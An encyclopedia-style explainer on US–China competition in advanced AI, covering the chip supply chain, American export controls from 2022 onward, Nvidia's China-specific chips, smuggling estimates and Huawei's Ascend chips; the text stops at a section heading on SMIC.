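# US–China competition over advanced AI models and the older technology rivalry beneath it

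## Background: frontier models, chips and the older technology contest

The companies that build the most capable AI models are nearly all American or Chinese, and both governments treat leadership in AI as a source of economic and military power. President Donald Trump summed up the American view in September 2026 as "whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Five ways the US and China clash over AI*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with China's DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The two countries had already been in a dispute over semiconductors for several years when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In that dispute, Washington restricts what China may buy, Beijing spends heavily to make its own chips, and each country holds supplies that the other needs. Most of the laws that now bear on AI come from it.

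### Frontier models and what they need

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A single model can write computer code, translate, summarise legal files and answer questions about chemistry. Some writers also make potential danger part of the definition. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, uses the term for highly capable models that could have dangerous capabilities.

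A model consists of its weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output. Developers set the weights by training the model on trillions of words of text. The model predicts what comes next in a passage, and the training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. In a later stage, the model works through tasks such as programming problems, and the program adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. Each use of the finished model takes far less computing power (compute) than training does, but a popular model has millions of users, and a model that works unattended for hours uses much more compute than one that answers a question.

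Engineers measure training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. In January 2025 the US government wrote a rule to control the export of weights from closed models, those whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, so one H100 would need more than 3,000 years to reach that threshold. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so a realistic speed is perhaps a third of the peak. At that speed, 100,000 H100s would reach it in about 35 days. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so together they would draw up to 70 megawatts, before cooling and networking.

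China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) lists a large scientific workforce and abundant data among the country's strengths. But China does not have enough advanced chips, because of how the world makes them.

### The chain that produces an AI chip

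Engineers at a firm such as Nvidia design an AI chip by laying out tens of billions of transistors with specialised software, then send the finished file to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. The foundry builds the circuit in layers on a silicon disc, or wafer, using light to project each layer's pattern onto it. This projection step, lithography, limits how small the features can be. Older machines use deep-ultraviolet light at 193 nanometres. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and print much finer lines in a single exposure. A factory without EUV can partly match this by exposing the same layer several times, but that adds steps and defects.

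The product is a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating. A fast die wastes much of its computing power if data reaches it slowly, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside it. Ordinary packaging cannot provide enough connections between the two, so TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, sets them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a method it calls CoWoS. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes this method and the output it allows. Epoch AI estimates that the foundry makes the logic dies roughly 16 weeks before a chip ships and that packaging follows about eight weeks later, by which time the memory must be on hand.

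| Link | Leading firms | Where they are | Chinese counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States | Huawei's HiSilicon, Cambricon, Biren |
| Design software | Cadence, Synopsys | United States | Empyrean |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | None on the market |
| Other chipmaking equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan | Naura, AMEC |
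| Advanced logic fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | CXMT |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | JCET |

The chip industry as a whole looks less lopsided than this. Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025) gives the United States 47% of manufacturing equipment but only 10% of wafer fabrication. Japan has 26% of equipment and the European Union 18%, which leaves under a tenth for everyone else, including China. Taiwan has 18% of fabrication, and Japan and South Korea have 17% each. But these totals cover every kind of chip, including the simple ones in washing machines. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC alone fabricates about 90% of advanced chips. In design, MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* gives American firms 85% and Chinese firms 5%.

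The scarcest part of the AI chip supply chain changes from year to year. In late 2024 and early 2025 it was packaging, when Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output. Then memory ran short. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about seven million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before a new American export control ended those sales. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of the four American designers' spending on components. A country that wants to leave the American supply chain therefore has to replace several parts of it at once, because even a good Chinese chip design needs a foundry, machines for that foundry, and memory for the finished die.

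### How American export controls work

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending listed goods, software or technology abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

US export controls cover all items of American origin, wherever they are, and foreign goods in which controlled American parts exceed a set share of the value, 25% for most sales to China, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. Whether a covered item needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, to which the strictest chip rules apply.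 In May 2026, Mondaq reports, BIS confirmed that advanced computing goods need a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country, even when the buyer is located elsewhere.

BIS reviews each licence application under a stated policy. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant makes a case for an exception, so for most firms the licence requirement is close to a ban.

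The Entity List applies this treatment to named organisations. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, may list an organisation when specific facts give them reasonable cause to believe that it acts, or may act, against US security or foreign policy interests. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) states that they need a majority to add a name and unanimity to remove one. Requirements differ between entries, but the bureau says the review policy is "most commonly, a presumption of denial". The list's weakness is that it restricts only the organisations it names. The Congressional Research Service points out that a listing covers only the named parts of a firm, and that CXMT, which leads China's effort to make HBM, was still unlisted in September 2025 and free to buy American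 equipment.

The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to goods made abroad, even those with no American parts. A foreign maker needs an American licence to sell a product if it was made with specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment derives from them, and if the product or its buyer falls within one of the rule's categories. Because practically every advanced chip factory uses American tools, the rule lets Washington block sales between two foreign companies. Legal critics object that states normally regulate only their own territory and nationals, and that a security exception has limited reach when the goods are ordinary consumer products.

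### The contest up to 2021

China's ambition to replace foreign chips is older than the American restrictions. In 2014 its government adopted a policy of building a world-leading industry in every part of the semiconductor supply chain by 2030. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan issued the next year, covered ten sectors and aimed for 70% domestic content in core components and materials by 2025. American suppliers benefited at first. Their exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service. But in Washington, the plan became the main evidence for the accusation that China was using subsidies and pressure on foreign firms to capture strategic industries.

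The Chinese government aimed to have China make its own chips before the export controls began. This weakens the argument, often made by opponents of the controls, that the controls drove China to do so. The argument still has some force, because a Chinese phone maker that could buy better American chips had little reason to help the government reach its goal.

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, depended on American suppliers. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to illegally shipping American technology to Iran. In April 2018 BIS concluded that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff involved and barred American firms from supplying it for seven years. Within weeks ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. Trump then took up the case with President Xi Jinping, and in July the Commerce Department lifted the ban in return for a $1 billion fine, $400 million in escrow and new management.

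BIS treated Huawei, a much larger company, differently. In May 2019 it put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List, citing an indictment that accused the company of deceiving American authorities. It added 46 affiliates that August and 38 more, mostly cloud-computing units, a year later. The listing left a wide gap because Huawei designed its own phone chips and had TSMC make them in Taiwan, beyond the reach of the ordinary rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) responded in May 2020 with the first version of the foreign direct product rule aimed at a single company's purchases. It covered chips made to Huawei's designs, but Huawei could still buy standard chips that others had designed. In August BIS closed that route by extending the rule to any sale where the seller knew that a covered item would go into a Huawei product, or where Huawei was a party.

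TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020. Huawei sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, that November, and its revenue fell by nearly 29% in 2021, partly because of the sale. The rule is still in use. In June 2026 Bosch, the German engineering group, agreed to pay a $36 million penalty for selling Huawei about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and automotive software without a licence (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Robert Bosch GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS*, 2026).

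The United States kept EUV machines out of China by persuading an ally, the Netherlands, not to allow their sale. The Dutch government licensed ASML to sell one to a Chinese customer in 2018, but let the licence lapse in 2019 after American officials lobbied against the sale. ASML has not delivered an EUV machine to China since.

In December 2020 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put SMIC, China's leading foundry, on the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for export licences covering equipment needed only to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. ZTE and Huawei had faced restrictions over their alleged conduct, whereas SMIC's strictest restrictions depended on how advanced its chips were. In October 2022 BIS extended that approach to all of China, with limits based on a chip's computing power.

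### Strategic stability, and whether this is an arms race

The terms for judging whether such a rivalry is dangerous come from nuclear strategy. Strategic stability is usually defined as a combination of crisis stability, in which neither side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis, and arms-race stability, in which neither has an incentive to build up its forces. Kurita's *Revisiting Strategic Stability* uses this definition, and PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) takes it as its baseline.

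In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling reasoned that if each side's missiles can destroy the other's on the ground, both have an advantage in firing first. Each side knows this, so in a crisis either might strike only because it fears that the other is about to. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, argues that an arms race comes from the same fear working over years instead of hours. A government that worries about a first strike can launch, raise its alert level, move existing weapons or build new ones, depending on how much time it has. Acton's example of moving existing weapons is the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba. Khrushchev had learned in early 1962 that Washington had examined a first-strike plan, and this seems to have contributed to his decision.

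Acton accepts critics' long-standing objection that wars start over politics and seldom over the vulnerability of missiles. He argues only that once relations have broken down, for whatever reason, it is better that nobody feels pressed to shoot first.

Governments also use the term much more loosely, sometimes to mean the absence of war and sometimes to mean harmonious relations in general. The phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability", which the American and Chinese leaders now use, seems closer to these loose senses than to Schelling's. Acton notes that Chinese scholars have doubted whether the classic concept fits the two countries at all, because they think it assumes a balance of forces that did not exist.

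For AI, crisis stability concerns whether a government would sabotage a rival's data centres out of fear of what a nearly finished model could do. Arms-race stability concerns whether fear of the rival's next model makes each side build faster. Acton counts conventional weapons that can destroy nuclear forces as part of the nuclear balance. By the same reasoning, an AI system that could locate hidden submarines would itself be part of that balance.

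Scholars mostly resist the popular name for the competition, "arms race". Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, finds that they tend to reject the label for AI as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon system, but accept it for military applications. An agreement that removed every military fear would slow American cloud companies only a little, because they would buy most of their chips to serve customers even if China had no AI industry. But the same chips also have military uses. The Straits Times reports that at least seven university laboratories that support China's armed forces have tried to obtain advanced Nvidia chips. "Technology race" is the more accurate term, though such a race can still be dangerous. In one model in Hatz's review, by Stafford and colleagues, which combines arms races with patent races, the race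 is particularly dangerous when the competitors are closely matched.

### Layering

The contest over AI models is layered on older contests over chips, trade and industry. Dependence, borrowed tools and bargaining link these layers.

The plainest link between the competition over models and the older technology contest is that models need chips, so restricting chips restricts models after some delay. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export limits. But developers can partly work around such limits by using less compute or building on models that others have released. Jin and colleagues tracked how often programmers copied public code repositories for language models to work on them. Around major American policy events, weekly copies per repository rose by 0.143 for repositories associated with China and by 0.012 for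 American ones. Chinese policy already favoured open software before the controls, and popular Chinese models appeared in the same years, so the controls may explain only part of the difference.

The United States regulates chips and AI models partly with borrowed tools, laws written for one kind of object and applied to another. The first foreign direct product rule dates from 1959 and covered military goods. BIS applied it to phone chips in 2020 and later to AI chips. The January 2025 rule on model weights gave them a classification number in the export list, as machine parts have. The second Trump administration rescinded that rule, then in June 2026 imposed a licence requirement on two of Anthropic's models. These laws fit poorly in places. Exporting a chip means shipping it, but anyone who holds a model's weights can copy the file, and a customer can use a chip in another country without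 moving it.

Governments bargain by trading technology controls for concessions elsewhere. China's main source of leverage is its hold on rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in motors, vehicles and weapons. In July 2025 BIS dropped new licence requirements on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms. That September BIS extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed ones. The rule would have covered an estimated 20,000 firms in China alone, according to *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026). After Trump and Xi met in October, Washington suspended the rule until November 2026, and China suspended its new rare-earth controls in return (Debevoise, *U.S.-China Tensions*, 2026).

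Some former US officials object that earlier administrations refused to negotiate over controls of this kind, and that a restriction justified by national security should not be bargained over. The argument for the trades is that American arms makers need the magnets. The drawback is easier to see in the Entity List, which becomes less effective as listed companies change their names or buy through new intermediaries. From 2018 to 2024, BIS added to the list every 35 days on average, according to Koren and Spicher, but it added nothing between October 2025 and late June 2026.

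## The chip export rules of October 2022 and their successors

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule that covered AI chips, the machines that make advanced chips, and the Americans who help Chinese factories run those machines. The bureau justified the rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) by saying that China's armed forces were using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, improve autonomous systems for tasks such as radar and jamming, and design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and that the Chinese state was using AI surveillance to track its own citizens. The stated aim was to limit China's access to advanced chips, and the means of making them, for such uses.

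Older American controls on support for weapons programmes generally applied only if a person knew what the work was for. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that military-civil fusion, China's policy of joining civilian industry to the defence sector, had made it too hard to determine what the work was really for. The October 2022 rule therefore required a licence to export the most capable chips to any buyer in China.

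### Chips, factories and people

A chip needed a licence if it both scored at least 4,800 on a measure that multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Most applications faced a presumption of denial. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to chips of this class made abroad and bound for China, since TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. A wider version of that rule applied to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including seven national supercomputing centres and the facial-recognition firms SenseTime and Megvii.

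For factories, BIS drew the line by the type of chip produced. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists three thresholds:

- logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, with transistors that rise from the silicon instead of lying flat
- DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, at 18 nanometres or below
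- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more

A seller who knew that a factory in China made chips beyond any of these thresholds needed a licence to ship it anything under American jurisdiction, including ordinary goods not on the control list. BIS applied a presumption of denial to Chinese-owned factories but promised to judge plants owned by multinationals case by case, which mattered to Samsung and SK Hynix because both have large factories in China.

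The October 2022 rules also restricted people, which let them cover more than controls on goods could. They required any "US person" to get a licence before shipping, helping to ship or servicing equipment for an advanced Chinese chip factory, even if the equipment had no American content. The term covers citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the United States. Within days, ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

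BIS expected the whole package of rules to produce about 1,700 extra licence applications a year, 1,600 of them due to chips and 50 due to the newly listed equipment.

### How Nvidia designed the H800, and what BIS changed in October 2023

BIS had included chip-to-chip speed because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results. But a chip needed a licence only if it crossed both limits, so Nvidia could avoid the rule by lowering one. The H800 kept the H100's full computing power for AI work, but Nvidia cut the speed of its direct link to other chips from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. The standard connection to the server added another 128, bringing the total to 528, below the limit of 600. Programmers can partly make up for a slower link by writing software that sends less data between chips, and DeepSeek trained its best-known models on the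 H800.

BIS corrected this a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped chip-to-chip speed, the feature around which Nvidia had designed its China-specific chips, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Total processing performance (TPP) took over as the main measure:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and the 2 in the formula counts these two steps. Bit length is the size of the numbers. The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or about 15,800. Using 8-bit numbers gives the same TPP because the chip handles twice as many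 of them. Sellers must use the rate for ordinary calculations, not the doubled figures that Nvidia advertises for data containing many zeros.

A manufacturer could have evaded a limit on TPP alone by dividing the computing power of one restricted chip among several small ones. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the revision was meant to counter this workaround. BIS therefore added performance density, a measure that is high for a small modern chip even though its TPP is low. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with advanced processes.

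Under the main entry, a data-centre chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A second entry covers weaker chips. According to Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, these have either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. For chips just below the main limit, a seller could notify BIS before shipping to China, and BIS would then decide whether the sale needed a licence. The new measure also covered some powerful gaming chips.

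Nvidia's specifications, with density worked out for the H100's 814 square millimetres of silicon, give these results:

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Direct link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | 80 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | 80 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | 96 |
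| H200 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | 141 |

The H800 had more than three times the permitted TPP, so Nvidia could no longer sell it to China without a licence. Nvidia designed its replacement, the H20, to fall just below the thresholds. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is 32 points below the 2,400 at which the first band of the weaker entry starts, and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 at which the second starts. Nvidia reached these figures by disabling most of the computing units on a piece of silicon as large as the H100's, which keeps the density low. Since the rules no longer limited link speed, Nvidia gave the H20 the full 900 gigabytes a second, which it had reduced for the H800.

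### The memory bandwidth that TPP misses

The H20 has about 15% of the H100's computing power but reads its memory about 20% faster. TPP does not include memory, and the 2022 rule expressly excluded connections to memory from its speed limit.

The rule's omission of memory bandwidth matters most when a model is answering questions. A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word, and for each token the chip must read all the model's weights from memory. For a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, or 70 gigabytes, one full read takes an H100 about 21 milliseconds, an H20 17.5 and an H200 14.6. The arithmetic for each token, about 140 billion operations, takes an H20 less than half a millisecond, so the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for data. For a single user, the H20 would therefore write about 57 tokens a second and the H100 about 48, although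 the rule treats the H100 as almost seven times as powerful.

This advantage shrinks in commercial use. An operator serving dozens of users together can read the weights once and apply them to every request, so computing power becomes important again. Computing power also matters more when a model reads a long document, and in training. On the whole, the October 2023 limits restricted training much more than the everyday use of finished models.

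BIS later began to regulate chips by memory bandwidth without adding it to the definition of a controlled chip. In April 2025 it told Nvidia by letter that the H20, and any chip matching its memory bandwidth or link speed, needed a licence for China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then moved some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and the H200 meets both conditions. The rule did not change the control list, so the October 2023 limits still determine which chips need a licence, but a chip with more than three times the main limit can now receive one.

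### December 2024: memory and more machines

In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) counts eight new entries on the control list and eight revised ones, for HBM, chipmaking equipment, and the related software and technology. The controls covered memory with a bandwidth of more than two gigabytes a second per square millimetre of the stack, which included every type of HBM then in production. They did not cover memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could still ship the H20 with its 96 gigabytes.

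The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the rules' aims as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing the development of its semiconductor industry. In 2022 officials had identified the harm as military and police use of chips. By the end of 2024 the semiconductor industry itself had become a target, which makes it harder to argue that the controls leave ordinary Chinese business alone.

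BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024), and wrote two new foreign direct product rules to cover equipment made abroad. Some of the new requirements did not apply until 31 December, and buyers took advantage of the delay. The clearest example is the seven million HBM stacks that Samsung is thought to have shipped to China that month.

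In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires a foundry to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless it has accepted grounds for concluding otherwise. A Chinese designer can therefore no longer get an AI chip made simply by describing it as something else. In November 2026 BIS removed two of the ways to overcome this presumption for designers based in China and certain other countries, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

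### How far the allies' equipment controls match

The United States wrote the 2022 rule alone, and American toolmakers objected that Japanese and Dutch competitors could take their customers. In January 2023 the United States reached an understanding with the Japanese and Dutch governments. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands began requiring them in September for ASML's newer immersion lithography machines, the most precise deep-ultraviolet machines.

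In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over exports of two older ASML immersion lithography machines to advanced Chinese factories because the machines contained some American parts. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those two models in September 2024. That December, BIS issued a new rule on foreign-made equipment that exempted Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries, but not South Korea or Taiwan.

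The allied controls are close to the American ones for the most advanced lithography and looser elsewhere. Japan and the Netherlands did not adopt an equivalent of the US-persons rule, so a Dutch engineer could service a machine that an American colleague could not. Both countries also control exports mainly by type of machine, while the American rules can block even a simple part if the factory receiving it is advanced enough. Chinese foundries that have already installed several years' worth of machines depend on spare parts and repairs, so these differences may matter as much as the sale of new machines.

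### The AI Diffusion Rule

Earlier controls had mostly concerned China and other countries Washington regarded as adversaries. In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration published a rule that would have required a licence for advanced chips sent almost anywhere. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) describes three groups of countries: 19 low-risk destinations that could buy largely without restriction, 25 under embargo that could buy effectively nothing, and all others, which could buy up to a limit. The rule also contained the first export control on model weights. The administration intended the rule to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and allied countries.

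Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft and many governments objected to the rule. The chipmakers argued that countries facing a limit might turn to Chinese suppliers, as ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports. The European Commission complained that the rule would make dozens of countries "second-tier". Some American AI companies supported it. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

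The old text stayed in the federal code for another 18 months until it was replaced. In 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, concluded that the instruction not to enforce it was a rule that the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Officials also circulated a draft that would have required foreign owners of the largest installations to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States. They withdrew it in March 2026, while it was still at an early stage, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

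BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, in the same document that restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes BIS's statement in that document that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". BIS dropped the country groups and the control on model weights but kept the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The new rule still restricts exports to third countries, but to far fewer of them. It requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

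### How far the rules cut China's supply

Nobody can observe how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the rules, so the reduction in purchases can't be measured directly. Researchers have measured parts of it, and their results depend heavily on what they count.

One way to assess the rules is to compare the most powerful chip they restrict with the most powerful one they allow. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, calculate that restricted chips were up to 23.6 times as powerful, and that recent policy changes could reduce the difference to 3.54 times. The first figure is 6.7 times the second, which is also the ratio of the H200's computing power to the H20's. Allowing the H200 would therefore account for the whole change. These figures describe what the rules permit, not how many chips reached China.

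The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast in mid-2024 that Nvidia would deliver more than a million H20s to China that year. A million H20s equal about 150,000 H100s by total processing performance (TPP), but about 1.2 million by memory bandwidth. The first figure is correct for training and supports the view that the 2023 rule succeeded, while the second is correct for light everyday use and supports the view that it failed.

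In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s, they would have given China almost as much computing power as a million legal H20s. The range is wide because the evidence consists mostly of court cases, press reports and traders' offers.

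Installed computing power is a fourth measure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) collected data on about 500 systems and found 75% of their combined performance in the United States and 15% in China. The data covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese operators have good reason to hide what they own. American cloud companies would have spent more than Chinese ones even without the controls, so the rules can explain only some of the difference.

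### The case for the controls, and the case against

Three weeks before the first rule, Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said of the most important technologies that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Supporters of the controls argue that such a lead grows by itself. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the computing power of Nvidia's top data-centre chips for 16-bit calculations doubled every 1.43 years. If the best chips keep improving at that pace and the American limit stays fixed, a country held at the limit falls behind by a further factor of about four in three years and eleven in five. It also pays more for each calculation, since it takes almost seven H20s to match the computing power of one H100, and together they use nearly four times the electricity. Supporters add that a company with more compute can run more experiments and serve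 more customers, then spend the income on more chips.

The arithmetic holds only if the limit stays fixed, and the US government has since raised it in practice by allowing sales of the H200. The argument is weaker for memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the doubling time for memory size and bandwidth at more than three years, so a country held at a fixed level of memory bandwidth falls behind much more slowly. China, with its large electricity supply, can also supply the extra power more easily than most countries.

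Critics of the controls point first to the chips Nvidia redesigned to comply with them. The H800 supports their case, because it had the H100's full computing power and Chinese firms could legally buy it for several months in 2023. DeepSeek's use of it is good evidence that the first limit was poorly designed, but much weaker evidence against the stricter limit that replaced it. The H20 supports the critics less, because Nvidia had to give up about 85% of the H100's computing power to sell it under that limit.

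The cost to American companies is easier to document. Jin and colleagues note that the licence requirement on the H20 left Nvidia with a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, China supplied about $17 billion of Nvidia's revenue, or 13%. But Nvidia's total revenue more than doubled that year, and when chips are in short supply, the company can often replace lost Chinese sales with sales to other buyers. The loss would be more serious if demand elsewhere weakened, or if Chinese programmers became used to writing for Huawei's chips.

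That last possibility is part of the critics' strongest argument, that the controls speed up China's efforts to do without American technology. Jin and colleagues find that after the 2022 rule Chinese research shifted, relative to American research, towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models and running them on small devices. They describe an association and do not claim to have proved that the rule caused the shift. ChatGPT appeared less than eight weeks after the October rule and gave researchers everywhere a reason to study how to run large models with less compute, so the effects of the two events are hard to separate.

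Critics of the controls have to explain how Chinese firms would replace Nvidia when the same rules deny them the best chipmaking machines. An embargo on chips gives Chinese suppliers a protected market, but the controls on equipment and high-bandwidth memory limit how many chips they can make. Licensing more American chips would shrink that protected market, while gaps in the equipment controls would help Chinese suppliers fill it.

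## Huawei's Ascend chips, TSMC's Arizona plants and the two industrial policies

Huawei has gained more than any other company from the export controls that restrict Nvidia's sales in China. It designs the Ascend AI chips, has SMIC make them, and sells them in large clusters with its own software. In the first half of 2026, Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China and Nvidia shipped 678,000, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026). Nvidia's shipments had fallen 44% in a year, leaving it with 34% of the market.

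ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reports that Eric Xu, a senior Huawei executive, says Ascend already outsells Nvidia in China, while Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang as saying that his company's Chinese share had "dropped to zero". IDC may be counting chips that reached China through other sellers, or weaker models than the ones Huang had in mind. Both men also had a reason to exaggerate, since Xu wants customers and Huang wanted Washington to let Nvidia sell more.

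### What an Ascend chip can do

Huawei's main chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, has less computing power than its predecessor, the 910C. The table compares both with Nvidia's chips by total processing performance (TPP), calculated from published speeds.

| Chip | On sale from | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | about 15,800 | 80 | 3.35 |
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | about 12,500 | 128 | 3.2 |
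| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 8,000 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 8,000 | 144 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 54,000 | 288 | 8.0 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 140,000 | 288 | 19.2 to 22 |

Huawei's Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, which is four years older. Nvidia's B300 has almost seven times as much as the 950, and its Rubin chip has 17.5 times as much. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire compared the two companies' published plans in December 2025 and found a similar gap, seventeenfold by late 2027. McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, argues for keeping the export controls.

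Huawei's Ascend chips perform somewhat worse than their specifications suggest. McGuire cites DeepSeek's finding that the 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, although its total processing performance (TPP) is 79% of the H100's. The 910C's performance was therefore about a quarter lower than its TPP implied, probably because of software.

Nvidia's lead over Huawei narrows when price and memory are taken into account. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, Nvidia's chip provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar. The 950DT could be a sensible purchase for a customer who mainly runs finished models, because memory often limits speed in that work. However, Huawei raised the chip's price by 60% in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip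 to take on Nvidia*. If Epoch AI's assumed price does not already include that increase, the B300 provides more memory bandwidth per dollar.

### Making the chips at SMIC

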